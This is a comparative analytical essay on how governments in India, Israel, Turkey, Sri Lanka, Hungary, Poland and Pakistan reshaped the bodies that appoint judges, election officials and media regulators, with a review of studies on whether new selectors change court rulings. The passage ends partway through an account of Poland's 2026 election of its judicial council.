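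Parliament passed an Act in December 2023 that kept the panel at three members but replaced the Chief Justice with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister picks. The prime minister and that minister can now form a majority by themselves, whereas on the court's panel the prime minister had to persuade either the opposition leader or the Chief Justice.

Dipankar Datta (2026), one of two judges who heard a challenge to the Act, quotes sections of it in his opinion in *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India on 23 September, 2026*. Those sections do not set a required number of votes, and they let the panel regulate its own procedure. In practice, the opposition member has not been able to stop an appointment. The opposition's representative dissented in March 2024 and again in February 2025, and the president appointed the majority's candidates both times.

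Two other clauses weaken the opposition's position further. The law minister and two senior civil servants draw up a list of five names, so the government also controls the screening, and the panel may choose somebody who is not on the list. Under the Act, a vacancy on the panel does not by itself invalidate an appointment, so an opposition leader who stayed away in protest would probably achieve nothing.

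The petitioners' main complaint, as the Supreme Court of India (2024) summarised it, is that the Act dilutes the 2023 judgment by putting a minister in the Chief Justice's place. At a hearing in May 2026, one of their lawyers read out a question from the parliamentary debate on the bill: if the prime minister and his minister are going to be the majority, why have a committee at all (Live Law, *Challenge To Election Commissioners' Law*, 2026)? One reason may be that a committee makes the choice look shared. It also lets the opposition leader see the names and object publicly, which has some value, though much less than a veto.

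The government told the court in 2024 that a commission's independence does not come from having a judge help select its members. It also had a good argument about parliament's powers. Thomas reported in the *Hindustan Times* that, at the start of the 2026 hearings, the judges observed that the earlier ruling was only meant to fill a legal vacuum and could not apply to a law parliament had since enacted. There is also a case for keeping the Chief Justice out of the selection, because the Supreme Court hears disputes about the commission's decisions.

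Whether the Act was a legitimate reform depends partly on what it is compared with. It is a small improvement on the seventy years in which ministers chose alone, but it returns control to the government when compared with the panel it replaced. Even if the arguments against a judge are right, the seat did not have to go to a minister, because Parliament could have given it to a retired judge or required all three members to agree. A week after the hearings began, the judges questioned the minister's place and said that the process must both be independent and look independent, according to South First's *‘The third member should be neutral’* (2026).

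The Act has been in force throughout the litigation. The Supreme Court Observer's *Challenges to the Appointment of Election Commissioners Act, 2023* recounts that in January 2024 the court refused to suspend the Act, and that in March one of the commissioners unexpectedly resigned, shortly before a general election. The new panel filled the empty seats within days.

The two judges ruled on 23 September 2026, but only on whether they should decide the case themselves. The Attorney General had first defended the Act, then argued that a question this important needed at least five judges. Satish Chandra Sharma wanted a larger bench, but Datta refused to send the case on. Datta also warned of executive control over appointments, reasoning that a minister picked by the prime minister cannot defy him, according to The New Indian Express' *PM-picked minister can't defy him* (2026). Because the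 judges disagreed, the Chief Justice must now form a suitable bench, according to Rediff's *SC delivers split verdict on law excluding CJI from picking CEC* (2026). That bench could strike down the Act, as the court did in 2015 with a new commission for choosing judges. Unless it does, the government keeps its majority on the panel.

### The lawyers' seats in Israel

Israel's Judicial Selection Committee chooses judges for all levels of court. Since 1953, its nine members have included two representatives of the Israel Bar Association. In March 2025 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted to replace them with two jurists qualified to sit on the Supreme Court, one to be chosen by members of the governing coalition and the other by members of the opposition. The law also changed the number of votes needed to choose a Supreme Court judge (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

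| | Before | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court justices | 3 | 3 |
| Coalition side | 3 (two ministers and, by tradition, one Knesset member) | 4 |
| Opposition side | 1, by tradition | 2 |
| Bar Association | 2 | 0 |
| Votes needed for a Supreme Court judge | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9, including one from each side |
| Can the three justices block together? | Yes | No |
| Can the coalition side block together? | Yes | Yes |
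| Can the opposition side block together? | No | Yes |

The lower threshold matters at least as much as the lawyers' seats. When the committee needed seven votes, the three justices could together veto their future colleagues. With a threshold of five, the four coalition members need only one of the two opposition members and no judges.

Lower-court appointments still need five votes, but the majority must now include a judge as well as a member from each side. Previously the two lawyers were often in a strong position, because they could reach five votes with either the three justices or the three coalition members.

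This change differs from Hungary's and Poland's because it gave the opposition a veto. Judges and the legal profession lost influence to politicians on both sides. According to the news agency TPS-IL (2025), the law was a weaker version of a 2023 plan and was based on a compromise between the justice minister, Yariv Levin, and the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar. The opposition rejected the compromise and boycotted the final vote, which the coalition won by 67 to 1. Opposition leaders promised to repeal the law.

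The Knesset gave the court four reasons for removing the bar. Lawyers have a conflict of interest when they decide whether to promote judges they appear before. The association had involved itself in national politics. In one case, investigators had suspected a bar representative of advancing candidates in return for a bribe. Lawmakers also wanted elected representatives to have more influence. Simcha Rothman, who steered the law through the Knesset, added the broader principle that no authority should appoint itself, in a statement reproduced by the advocacy group AFSI (AFSI's *Rothman Announces Crucial Step*).

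The justices asked why replacing lawyers with other lawyers would solve a conflict of interest. The Knesset replied that the bar's representatives were especially exposed to such conflicts because they owed their seats to voters with a financial interest in judges' decisions. That is a fair answer about the bar, but it does not explain why politicians should choose the people for both seats, when law faculties or retired judges could have provided professional members without clients in court.

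Rothman's principle is also broader than he needed. The three justices could block candidates, but they needed four more votes to choose one, so the court did not appoint its own members.

The main objection to the law is that judges might try to please politicians to win promotion. Justice Alex Stein asked whether an ambitious district judge would feel a need to "find favor in the eyes of politicians". The Knesset answered that everyone already knows who supported whom, and that judges have a duty to detach themselves from their supporters. That duty may not be enough to keep a judge detached from people whose votes the judge will need again in five years.

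The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Dangerous Politicization of Judicial Appointments* also objects to the opposition's veto, because a combative opposition could block every appointment, including those to the lowest courts. The Knesset acknowledged this risk and described it as the tradeoff for requiring broad agreement.

For the Supreme Court, the law has a fallback rule, which the committee may use once in each Knesset's term if two seats stay empty for a long time. The coalition and opposition sides each submit a list of candidates, and the other members choose from it. If they don't choose in time, the members who submitted the list can eventually make the choice themselves. This gives a side that wants its own favourite a reason to offer names the others will refuse, and then wait. The likely result is balanced, with one judge from each camp, but the law was supposed to produce agreement.

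All eleven justices of the Supreme Court heard petitions against the law in the summer of 2026. The petitioners included the bar, civil rights groups and opposition lawmakers, according to JNS's *Israeli High Court hears petitions against law reshaping judicial selection committee*. The court had already ordered the Knesset and the government to explain why it should not strike the law down. The Knesset replied that judges may not invalidate a Basic Law, which has constitutional status in Israel, merely because they prefer the old system.

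The election made the case less important. The law was to take effect when the next Knesset began its term, and in the vote of 27 October 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc fell to 53 of the 120 seats. The other parties won 67, of which the Arab parties held 19. They had not formed a government by mid-November, but they had enough votes to legislate, as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws* explains.

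A bill to restore the old committee passed its preliminary vote on 18 November and its first reading on 30 November. Its explanatory notes propose returning to the arrangement that applied just before the law took effect (The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading*). So the law had apparently taken effect with the new Knesset, and the court had not struck it down. On 7 December a special committee sent the repeal bill to the full Knesset for its final votes, due the same day, according to Israel National News' *Bill to repeal change Judicial Selection Committee composition approved in committee* (2026).

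Parts of the 2025 law are defensible as reform. The bar did have a conflict of interest, and a court that can veto its own future members can become a closed group. The delayed start also counts in the law's favour, because the coalition that passed it could not be sure of still being in power when it took effect, and in fact was not. The weakest part of the law is that it requires a judge's vote to appoint a magistrate but not to appoint a Supreme Court justice.

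### Turkey's judicial council in 2010 and 2017

Turkey's judicial council appoints, promotes, transfers and disciplines judges and prosecutors. It also chooses the members of the Court of Cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, and most members of the Council of State, the highest administrative court. Two constitutional amendments within seven years almost completely changed how the judicial council's own members are chosen.

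| Who fills the seats | Until 2010 | From 2010 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice minister and the minister's deputy, by virtue of office | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| President, from shortlists by the two highest courts | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The two highest courts | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Judges and prosecutors of the lower courts | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The Justice Academy, which trains judges | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| President, without a shortlist | 0 | 4 | 4 |
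| Parliament | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 22 | 13 |

The two highest courts proposed five of the old council's seven members, and the council in turn chose the members of those courts. Thousands of lower-court judges, whose careers depended on the council, had no vote. The governing party, the AKP, had been in conflict with senior judges for years and had an obvious interest in ending this arrangement, but so did many people who did not support the AKP.

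In September 2010, 58 percent of voters approved the new council in a referendum on a package of amendments that they had to accept or reject as a whole. The European Commission and the Venice Commission both welcomed the change. Judges and prosecutors would elect 15 of the 22 members, well above the European standard of at least half, and the lower courts would have representatives for the first time. The council also gained its own staff and budget, which the justice ministry had previously controlled. The main reservation abroad was that the minister still chaired the council. Turkish opponents were more worried, because they expected the government to use the new seats to take over the judiciary.

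The result depended on how many candidates each judge or prosecutor could vote for. Parliament's text allowed only one. The opposition petitioned the Constitutional Court, which struck out that limit before the referendum, so judges and prosecutors could vote for as many candidates as there were seats.

Suppose 100 judges fill seven seats and split into groups of 40, 30 and 30, each with its own list of candidates. If every judge has seven votes, the largest group's seven candidates get 40 votes each and win every seat. If every judge has one vote, the largest group can win only about three seats, because it must divide its 40 votes among its candidates.

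In the first election to Turkey's council, in October 2010, a list that critics linked to the justice ministry swept the lower-court seats. Poland's 2017 law also ended up without a one-vote rule, but in Turkey a court removed the rule at the request of the government's opponents. The European standard mainly covers how many members judges elect, and much less how they vote, which may be why the 2010 council looked better from abroad than it turned out to be.

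By 2017 the government disliked the result too. It said followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, its former allies, had organised to win the council elections, and it blamed them for the attempted coup of July 2016. It justified a second change by saying that elections had divided judges into factions and that a council chosen by elected politicians would have more democratic legitimacy. Voters approved the change with just over 51 percent in a referendum held under a state of emergency.

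Judges no longer elect any members. The president appoints four of the thirteen. Since 2018 he has also appointed the minister and the minister's deputy, who hold two more seats, so he fills six, one short of a majority. Parliament fills the other seven. The same amendments allow the president to lead a political party, and when that party also controls parliament, it can fill the whole council. The Venice Commission, which had praised the 2010 version, warned in 2017 that the new one would seriously endanger judicial independence.

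For each seat that parliament fills, a joint committee picks three candidates. The full parliament then elects one by a two-thirds vote of its members, or three fifths in a second round. If both rounds fail, officials draw lots between the two candidates with the most votes. In 2017 the three-fifths threshold didn't require support from other parties, because the AKP and its nationalist ally, the MHP, together had enough seats to meet it.

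A majority that falls short of three fifths can still have an advantage in the draw. In a parliament of 600, a government with 320 seats could give two candidates 160 votes each. The other 280 members would need to give more than 160 votes to one candidate to get a name into the draw, and would then have only a 50% chance of winning the seat. They would also need the committee to have shortlisted a candidate they liked.

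The members who took their seats in 2025 serve four-year terms, so the 2017 arrangement will last until 2029 unless somebody amends the constitution again. The 2010 change was arguably a legitimate reform with a bad voting rule. The case for the 2017 change is much weaker, because a government worried about one faction winning every elected seat could have restored the one-vote limit.

### Consent and advice in Sri Lanka

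Sri Lanka's presidents used to choose on their own who sat on watchdog commissions, such as those for elections, the police, human rights and bribery. Since 2001 parliament has amended the constitution five times to change this, switching back and forth between requiring the president to get a council's consent and requiring the president only to consult a council.

| Amendment | Council | Members | What the president needed | Can the president choose alone? |
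|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th (2001) | Constitutional Council | 10 | The council's recommendation or approval | No |
| 18th (2010) | Parliamentary Council | 5 | The council's observations | Yes |
| 19th (2015) | Constitutional Council | 10 | Recommendation or approval | No |
| 20th (2020) | Parliamentary Council | 5 | Observations | Yes |
| 21st (2022) | Constitutional Council | 10 | Recommendation or approval | No |

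The ten-member council recommends people for the commissions, and the president appoints them. For senior offices such as Chief Justice and Attorney General, the president proposes a name and the council approves or rejects it. The prime minister, the Speaker and the leader of the opposition are always members. Choosing most of the others requires the agreement of more than one party, and since 2015 three of the ten have come from outside parliament. A decision that is not unanimous needs five votes.

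The five-member council consisted only of politicians: the Speaker, the prime minister, the opposition leader and two members of parliament, one chosen by the prime minister and one by the opposition leader. The opposition's share of seats rose to two in five, but the president could now appoint someone whom all five members opposed. Counting seats and thresholds works well for the other cases but would miss the council's loss of power.

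A council whose consent is required can block a president's candidates. In 2019 President Maithripala Sirisena complained to parliament that the Constitutional Council had rejected his candidates for senior judgeships. If he had only needed to ask for the council's observations, he could have appointed those candidates anyway.

When an appointment requires consent, the exact number of votes needed matters. In February 2024 the council voted on a candidate for police chief. People who challenged the appointment said that four members supported him, two opposed him and two abstained, and that the Speaker treated this as a tie and added a casting vote to reach five. The Supreme Court suspended the police chief that July while it considered the case.

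Those who wanted the council gone in 2010 could point out that it had hardly worked. President Chandrika Kumaratunga had refused to appoint the person it recommended to chair the election commission, so the commission was not formed. When the first members' terms ended in 2005, the smaller parties could not agree on who should fill their seat. President Mahinda Rajapaksa left the council empty and appointed commissioners directly. A president had helped cause both failures, yet the 18th Amendment gave the presidency the choice outright. It also removed the two-term limit on presidents.

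The 19th Amendment closed the gap more directly. If the president did not appoint the recommended commissioners within fourteen days, they took office anyway. This fallback rule favoured the selecting body, whereas previously the president could block appointments by not acting.

Supporters of the 20th Amendment argued that quarrels between the president and the prime minister after 2015 had paralysed the government, and that a directly elected president should be able to govern. This argument is reasonable for ministers and budgets but poor for the people who run elections or investigate bribery, because a president has the same conflict of interest over them however large his mandate. After an economic collapse drove President Gotabaya Rajapaksa from office in 2022, parliament voted 179 to 1 to restore the Constitutional Council through the 21st Amendment, which has governed these appointments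 since.

### New media bodies in Hungary and Poland

Before 2010, a board regulated broadcasting in Hungary. Each group in parliament nominated one member, the president and the prime minister jointly nominated the chair, and parliament elected them all by majority vote. The new Fidesz government merged the board with the telecommunications regulator and set up a five-member Media Council inside the merged authority. Parliament elects the council's members for nine years by a two-thirds vote.

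The threshold for election therefore went up, but the opposition still lost its seats. The governing alliance held two thirds of parliament, so it could elect anyone it managed to nominate. The law gave each parliamentary group one place on the nominating committee, as the old committee for constitutional judges had done, but weighted each group's vote by its size. If the groups could not nominate unanimously, two thirds of the weighted votes were enough, and the governing groups had those too. In October 2010 parliament elected five members, all of them the governing side's candidates.

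The prime minister appointed the president of the merged authority, who then became the only candidate to chair the Media Council. A 2013 amendment, adopted after talks with the Council of Europe, gave that appointment power to the head of state, but the prime minister still proposed the name.

Merging the regulators was sensible, since television, telephone and internet services increasingly used the same networks, and Britain had merged its regulators several years earlier. The old Hungarian board had also discredited party quotas in 2009, when it took national radio frequencies away from two popular stations and gave them to companies with links to the two main parties. Its chair resigned in protest. A new government had good reason to want a board that did not share out frequencies between the parties' allies. But it could have merged the two offices without changing how their members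 were chosen, and a council with only one side's candidates was still partisan.

The members elected in 2010 had nine-year terms, so they served through two parliamentary elections. Parliament chose their successors in December 2019, again only from the governing side's candidates. Those terms were due to run until 2028, past the elections of 2022 and 2026.

The PiS government in Poland faced a constitutional obstacle. Poland's 1997 constitution gives the National Broadcasting Council the task of protecting freedom of speech and the public interest in radio and television. The Council also had the main role in choosing who ran the public broadcasters. The Sejm chose two of its five members, the Senate one and the President two. Members had fixed terms, and in 2015 all five had been appointed before the PiS government took office.

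PiS left the Broadcasting Council and its members in place but took away its power to choose broadcasting executives. A law passed in the last days of 2015 temporarily gave that power to the treasury minister, and another in June 2016 gave it to a new body, the National Media Council. The Sejm elects three of the new council's five members, and the President appoints the other two from candidates proposed by the largest opposition groups. Decisions need a majority, so the three members elected by the Sejm's majority can hire and dismiss executives without the other two. Members of parliament can serve on the council, and the first three members the Sejm elected were PiS deputies.

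The government said that public media served the previous ruling parties and that it needed a body to hold public media to a public mission. It could also point to the opposition's two guaranteed seats, which the old council had not offered. As in India, those seats let the opposition see what the majority was doing but not stop it.

In December 2016 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the transitional law had wrongly excluded the Broadcasting Council from these appointments. But the National Media Council kept the power to make them, because by then it was operating under a separate law that the ruling did not cover. Its members chosen in 2022 have terms until 2028. The coalition that took office in December 2023 replaced the broadcasters' managers without the National Media Council, relying on the state's rights as owner of the companies.

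### Recognising the method in a draft law

The method alone does not prove capture, so it helps to check whether the government still needs someone else's agreement afterwards. Israel's 2025 law requires that agreement, and so did Turkey's 2010 amendment as parliament wrote it. India's Act, Turkey's 2017 amendment, Sri Lanka's 18th and 20th amendments and both media laws do not.

A second clue is when the change takes effect. Of the changes described here, only Israel's waited for an election. The people who made the other rules were the first to use them. A third clue is whether the remedy fits the complaint. The fitting remedy for factions in the Turkish council was a different voting rule, and for vacancies in Sri Lanka it was a deadline, but both governments gave the president more power instead.

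Poland's judicial council is similar to Turkey's case, because one law changed who elected most of its members at once. Hungary's committee for nominating constitutional judges is another similar case. Governments also combine methods. For example, Hungary's media law created a new selector and reweighted the votes of the committee that nominates the media regulator's members.

| Method | Cases | What to look for in the draft |
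|---|---|---|
| Replacing one member | India, 2023 | The committee stays the same size, but someone the government chooses takes the place of someone it does not choose. Check whether the government's members now reach the selection threshold. |
| Replacing a profession's seats | Israel, 2025 | A bar or similar body gives way to "jurists" or "public representatives", and another clause lets politicians pick them. A lower threshold may sit in the same bill. |
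| Redistributing a whole council | Turkey, 2010 and 2017; Poland's judicial council, 2017; Hungary's nominating committee, 2010 | The bill contains a new list of who elects the members, often with a new total or an early end to current terms. Check how many candidates each voter may support. |
| Turning consent into advice | Sri Lanka, 2010 and 2020 | "Approval" or "recommendation" becomes "observations" or "consultation". Check what happens if the council objects or stays silent. |
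| Creating a new selector | Hungary's Media Council, 2010; Poland's National Media Council, 2016 | The old body merges with another or keeps its name and members, while its powers move to a new body. Check who fills the first seats and for how long. |

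## Do new selectors change what courts and regulators decide?

A government that takes over the choice of judges presumably wants different judgments, but the new judges may not rule as it hoped, or there may be too few of them to win a vote. A court can also become friendlier to the government without any new judges, because the sitting judges give in to pressure. To isolate the effect of a new selector, researchers need to compare judges who were chosen in different ways but decide the same kinds of case.

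### Hungarian constitutional judges, 2010 to 2014

Szente (2016), in *The Political Orientation of the Members of the Hungarian Constitutional Court*, made such a comparison. He examined the 37 cases between the summer of 2010 and 2014 in which the full court reviewed a law or other measure of the new Fidesz majority and the judges disagreed. The cases covered subjects such as press freedom, the legal status of churches and the electoral system.

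The court does not publish its votes, so Szente counted judges who attached a dissenting opinion to a ruling as opposing it and all other judges as supporting it. Judges who disagree do not have to write a dissent, so this method probably understates how divided the court was.

Szente gave each pro-government position a 1 and each opposition position a 0, so a judge with a score of 0.8 took the government's side in 80 percent of cases. The coding required some judgment. For example, if the majority annulled a minor detail of a law and the dissenters wanted to annul all of it, Szente counted the majority as pro-government. He inferred the judges' political orientation from how well their votes matched the position of the side that had nominated them, and did not measure it separately.

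The averages below give each judge equal weight.

| Who nominated the judges, and when | Judges | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right, alone, from July 2010 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.97 |
| The right, before July 2010, with the other side's agreement | 3 | 0.53 | 0.36 and 0.78 |
| Both sides together | 1 | 0.43 | |
| The left, before July 2010, with the other side's agreement | 4 | 0.15 | 0.03 and 0.22 |

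The nine new judges averaged 0.75 and the eight older ones 0.33. But the left had nominated half of the older judges and none of the new ones. Comparing only the right's nominees cuts the gap roughly in half, to 0.75 against 0.53.

A government that chooses alone can reject all of the opposition's candidates and also pick more partisan candidates of its own. Szente argues that the old nominating committee had let each side block the other's more extreme candidates. His numbers fit that argument, but they include only three earlier judges of the right, and one of them, Barnabás Lenkovics, scored 0.78, higher than three of the new judges.

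Party ties did not fully predict the judges' scores either. István Balsai, the Fidesz politician, had the highest score on the court. But István Stumpf, who had been a minister in Orbán's first government and was advising him just before being nominated, scored only 0.45. Stumpf voted against the government more often in his first two years than he did later. Mihály Bihari, a former Socialist MP whom the new majority elected in 2010, scored 0.25. Without Bihari, the new judges' average rises to 0.81, the figure Szente emphasises.

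Bihari took part in 12 cases and Lenkovics in all 37, so some of the differences in the judges' scores may reflect which laws came up while each judge was serving. Leaving out unanimous decisions matters less. There were only nine, and when Szente added those he could use, Balsai's score hardly moved and the lowest score on the court rose from 0.03 to 0.15.

A bigger problem is that all the cases involved one government's laws, so they cannot show whether the new judges were loyal to Fidesz or would have deferred to any government. The votes of the left's nominees are also hard to interpret. European institutions criticised many of the same laws, so these judges may simply have been defending the constitution. Szente replies that this does not explain why their votes matched their parties' views so closely. But it could, because a good judge and an opposition party would both have opposed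 the laws if they were unconstitutional.

### The same court in later years

From 2016 the governing parties had nominated every member of the court, so their nominees could no longer be compared with opposition nominees. *Court-Packing Accomplished* (Szente, 2023) therefore examined the court's reasoning in politically important cases instead of counting votes.

At first the court resisted, striking down a law that let authorities punish homeless people for living in public spaces and parts of another law that took church status away from more than 300 religious groups. Parliament responded in 2013 by writing most of the annulled provisions into the constitution.

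Later the court became much more helpful to the government, sometimes by leaving cases undecided, which a count of its votes would not show. One law set conditions for foreign-funded universities that seemed designed to drive out the Central European University, founded by the financier George Soros. The court set up a working group, then waited for a ruling from the European Court of Justice. The university moved to Vienna in the meantime, and in 2021 the Hungarian court closed the case without deciding it.

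In 2016 the court also upheld different voting rules for two groups of Hungarians abroad. Those who lived there permanently, most of whom supported Fidesz, could vote by post, while those who were only away on election day had to go to an embassy or consulate. Szente chose such cases for their political importance, so they illustrate how the court helped the government but not how often it did so.

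The new judges were not the only cause. In October 2010 the court annulled a retroactive 98 percent tax on large severance payments to public officials, and parliament promptly restricted its power to review tax laws. In May 2011 the court accepted retroactive taxes that went back no further than the start of the current tax year. Parliament had elected two judges under the new procedure before the first ruling and elected no more before the second, so new appointments probably don't explain the shift. Szente describes the court as intimidated, although a tax that reaches back a few months is also easier to defend than one that reaches back further.

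Parliament also adopted a new constitution, repealed the court's earlier rulings and ended the right of any citizen to challenge a law. Szente reasonably argues that the constitution's text on basic rights did not change enough to explain the new case law. But the court's jurisdiction also changed, and a court that may not review most tax laws will annul fewer of them, even with the same judges.

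### Turkey and Poland

The constitutional amendments that redesigned Turkey's judicial council in 2010 also changed its Constitutional Court. They added six seats, introduced term limits and gave politicians a larger role in appointments. Varol, Pellegrina and Garoupa (2017), in *An empirical analysis of judicial transformation in Turkey*, tested the effect using a random sample of 200 of the court's cases from 2007 to 2014. They found a significant break in 2010, after which the court's ideological position became increasingly conservative, but no statistically significant change in who won cases.

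These two results are compatible because new judges can move a court's average position straight away but change a result only when they supply the deciding votes. The sample was also small, at about 25 cases a year, so the study could have missed a moderate change. A thesis by Sener at Sabancı University in Istanbul covered a longer period and looked at actions to annul laws, where the government usually has more at stake. In those cases, judges were significantly less likely to vote to find a law unconstitutional between 2010 and 2016 than between 2002 and 2010. Neither study can show how much of the change came from the new way of choosing judges, because the extra seats and term limits were introduced at the same time.

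Poland should be a better place to find out, since judges proposed by the new council often work in the same courts as colleagues appointed earlier. According to *A judge or a non-judge* (Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, 2024), 2,447 people had become judges at the new council's request since 2018, and they were a very diverse group. Yet no published study seems to compare their rulings with those of other judges.

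ruleoflaw.pl's *The President promotes Ziobro's ministerial colleagues* lists promoted judges who had worked for the minister of justice, Zbigniew Ziobro. One of the judges it describes was a court president who had signed letters of support for two candidates for the new council. That looks like a reward, but the list doesn't show how many judges without such ties were also promoted.

*Legal mobilisation within the populist Supreme Court in Poland* examines the professional backgrounds and narratives of judges who joined that court through the new council between late 2017 and 2023. It treats joining as support for the changes to the courts. But accepting a seat does not show how a judge will rule, since some may have just wanted the promotion.

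### A retirement rule in Pakistan

The best attempt to isolate the effect of who selects judges comes from Pakistan, where a 2010 reform gave a commission made up largely of judges the main role in choosing High Court judges. Mehmood (2021), in *The impact of Presidential appointment of judges*, treats the reform as ending the president's power to choose them. He drew a random sample of about 8,500 High Court cases from 1986 to 2019 and had a law firm code whether the state won each one. The state won about half the cases before the reform and about 40 percent afterwards.

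As Mehmood acknowledges, that drop proves little by itself. Pakistan had moved from military to democratic rule in 2008, after a protest movement by lawyers, and either the transition or the movement could have made judges bolder. So he used the rule that High Court judges retire at 62, an age 91 percent of them stay in office to reach. Some benches, such as the property bench in Peshawar, had judges who turned 62 in 2010, and the commission chose their successors. Others, such as the property bench in Rawalpindi, had no such vacancies and kept the judges they had. Judges' birthdays have nothing to do with politics, so the two groups of benches should have been similar in other ways.

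Mehmood estimates that a 10 percent rise in judges chosen by the commission reduced the state's win rate by about two percentage points. The effect was strongest in disputes over human rights and over land the state had seized. He found no effect in ordinary criminal cases, where politicians have less reason to care about the result.

He also checked whether any new judge, however chosen, would have had the same effect. Retirements between 2007 and 2009 brought in new judges under the old system, and the state's win rate did not change. The older judges also did not behave differently once commission appointees joined them. The commission's judges were about 35 percent less likely to have run for political office, which suggests the reform worked by bringing in different people.

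Mehmood's account of the old system is the study's weak point. According to The News' *Judicial reforms*, a Supreme Court judgment had already bound the president to follow the chief justice's recommendations. *Judicial Appointments in Pakistan* describes the 2010 reform as parliament's attempt to dilute the judiciary's unchallenged power over appointments. If so, the commission mainly took power from the chief justice, unless presidents had more influence in practice than the rule allowed. The study is still good evidence that a new selector can change rulings, but weaker evidence that presidential choice was the problem.

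### Comparing countries

*Constitutional rigidity and judicial independence* summarises studies of whether countries with stronger written protections for judges also have more independent judges in practice. Some found a weakly positive link, some found none, and some found a weakly negative one.

Melton and Ginsburg's *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014) is more encouraging about selection. It found that rules on choosing and removing judges, working in combination, were the only written protections that improved independence in practice. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries with other checks on the executive. It makes sense that the two kinds of rules work together, because a careful appointment procedure does little good if the government can dismiss the judges it produces. But this also means that the study does not show the effect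 of selection alone.

Garoupa and Ginsburg found little relationship between councils and judicial quality. After controlling for national income and legal tradition, they also found that neither giving a council strong powers nor filling most of its seats with judges, as supporters often recommend, predicted independence or quality. By 2005, the World Bank's rule-of-law rating had fallen in 39 of the countries that seem to have adopted a council after 1996 and risen in 27. This does not show that councils do harm, since a country may create one because its courts are already in trouble.

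Data that record only judges' share of the council's seats would also miss what happened in Poland, because the 2017 law left the number of judges on the council unchanged. Garoupa and Ginsburg's result is a good reason to doubt that a majority of judges is enough to protect a council, but they did not test whether it matters who chooses those judges.

### How much of this applies to regulators?

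The comparisons within Hungary's court and between Pakistan's benches are more convincing than the national comparisons, because the judges in each worked under the same constitution and mostly the same political pressure. They support the claim that changing the selector can alter decisions in cases the government cares about. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Hungary's figures come from only 17 judges and Pakistan's reform moved the power to choose judges away from politicians or a chief justice, whereas capture moves it towards the government.

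These studies all cover courts, and their numbers may not apply to regulators. A court mostly waits for others to bring it cases, whereas a regulator can often choose what to investigate. A captured regulator might therefore help the government mainly by not investigating its allies, and voting records would not show this.

Szente's method would also fail for Hungary's Media Council, which had no members from the other side to compare with the government's candidates. A regulator whose members' terms end in different years would be easier to study, because researchers could compare how it treated similar complaints before and after each replacement.

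## What happens to the new rules when the other side wins?

PiS lost its majority in Poland's October 2023 election. In Hungary's April 2026 election, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won two thirds of the seats in parliament. In 2026 both new governments filled posts under selection rules their opponents had written. The Polish coalition had twice failed to change the law, whereas Tisza could have changed the rule by itself but left it in place.

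### Poland's two failed repairs

When Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, it promised to let judges elect the fifteen judges on the National Council of the Judiciary again. Parliament passed a law for this in July 2024, and ODIHR's *Final Opinion on the Act Introducing Amendments* welcomed it. President Duda, who had proposed the bill behind the 2017 law, did not sign. As Bodnar (2026), in *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland*, explains, Duda asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the law first, which stopped it from taking effect. The Tribunal did not rule until November 2025. (Bodnar was the coalition's justice minister until the summer of 2025, so he is describing a dispute in which he took part.)

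Parliament passed a second version in January 2026. According to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), it would have let every judge vote, including those whom the disputed council had nominated. Candidates would have needed ten years as a judge and five years in their current court, which would have ruled out anyone recently promoted. Karol Nawrocki, Duda's successor and also an ally of PiS, vetoed the bill on 19 February.

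Nawrocki argued that the bill would divide judges into classes, and that it was unconstitutional for judges to choose the council's members. The second objection is hard to accept, since judges had chosen these members under the same constitution for twenty years. He proposed his own bill, with prison terms of up to ten years for judges who refuse to sit on panels, Polskie Radio reported. In June, the Venice Commission advised Poland not to pursue Nawrocki's bill.

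The coalition could not override the veto, because an override takes three fifths of the votes in the Sejm and the coalition had little more than half. Meanwhile, the terms of the council's fifteen judges were due to end on 12 May.

### The judges vote first

On 27 February the Sejm adopted what the government called plan B, by 237 votes to 199 (Notes from Poland, *Polish parliament pledges to take into account judiciary's picks for council*, 2026). The Sejm would elect the fifteen members under the 2017 law, but judges would vote first. The text quoted in 300Polityka's *Plan B ws. KRS Sejm przyjął uchwałę* (2026) commits the Sejm only to taking the judges' results "into account", within the limits of the existing law.

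Sixty judges stood as candidates, and in April the presidents of the appeal courts organised assemblies across the country to vote on them. About 60 percent of judges took part. XYZ's *National Council of the Judiciary reconstituted, but risks remain* reports that Dariusz Zawistowski of the Supreme Court came first with 4,201 votes and that the next fourteen candidates each received more than 3,000. All fifteen had the backing of the same four judges' associations, including Iustitia and Themis, which had opposed PiS's changes to the courts.

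One slate won every seat, as in Turkey in 2010, and the voting method was probably similar. Roughly 6,000 judges voted, and the top fifteen candidates received at least 45,000 votes between them. That is more than seven votes per voter, so each judge could support many candidates. Maciej Czajka, a judge in Kraków, told Radio Kraków that his colleagues had picked people they considered competent rather than simply voting for a list. The winners' totals differed by up to a thousand votes, which suggests that some judges did choose between individual candidates.

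The vote also had no basis in law. Czajka pointed out that no body had the authority to add up the regional results and declare a national one, so a losing candidate who doubted the count had nowhere to take a complaint.

### How the list got through the Sejm

Judges' votes guided the list but did not determine all of it. The coalition wanted to elect the top fifteen, but each group could put forward only nine names, so its party groups had to divide the fifteen among themselves. Some names came from several groups. For example, the Sejm's *Wykaz sędziów* (2026), the official list of candidates, shows three groups backing Karolina Bąk-Lasota.

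Two opposition groups also each claimed the place on the list that the 2017 law guarantees them. The far-right Confederation chose Łukasz Zawadzki. PiS chose Łukasz Piebiak, who had been a deputy justice minister in its government but lost that post after reports linked him to an online harassment campaign against judges. Zawadzki and Piebiak displaced two of the judges' fifteen candidates.

The Sejm votes on the list as a whole, so deputies had to support Piebiak to support the other thirteen. Paweł Śliz, who chaired the justice committee, called this the hardest decision of his life. He reasoned that leaving Piebiak off would have broken the law and given the President a perfect pretext for refusing to recognise the council.

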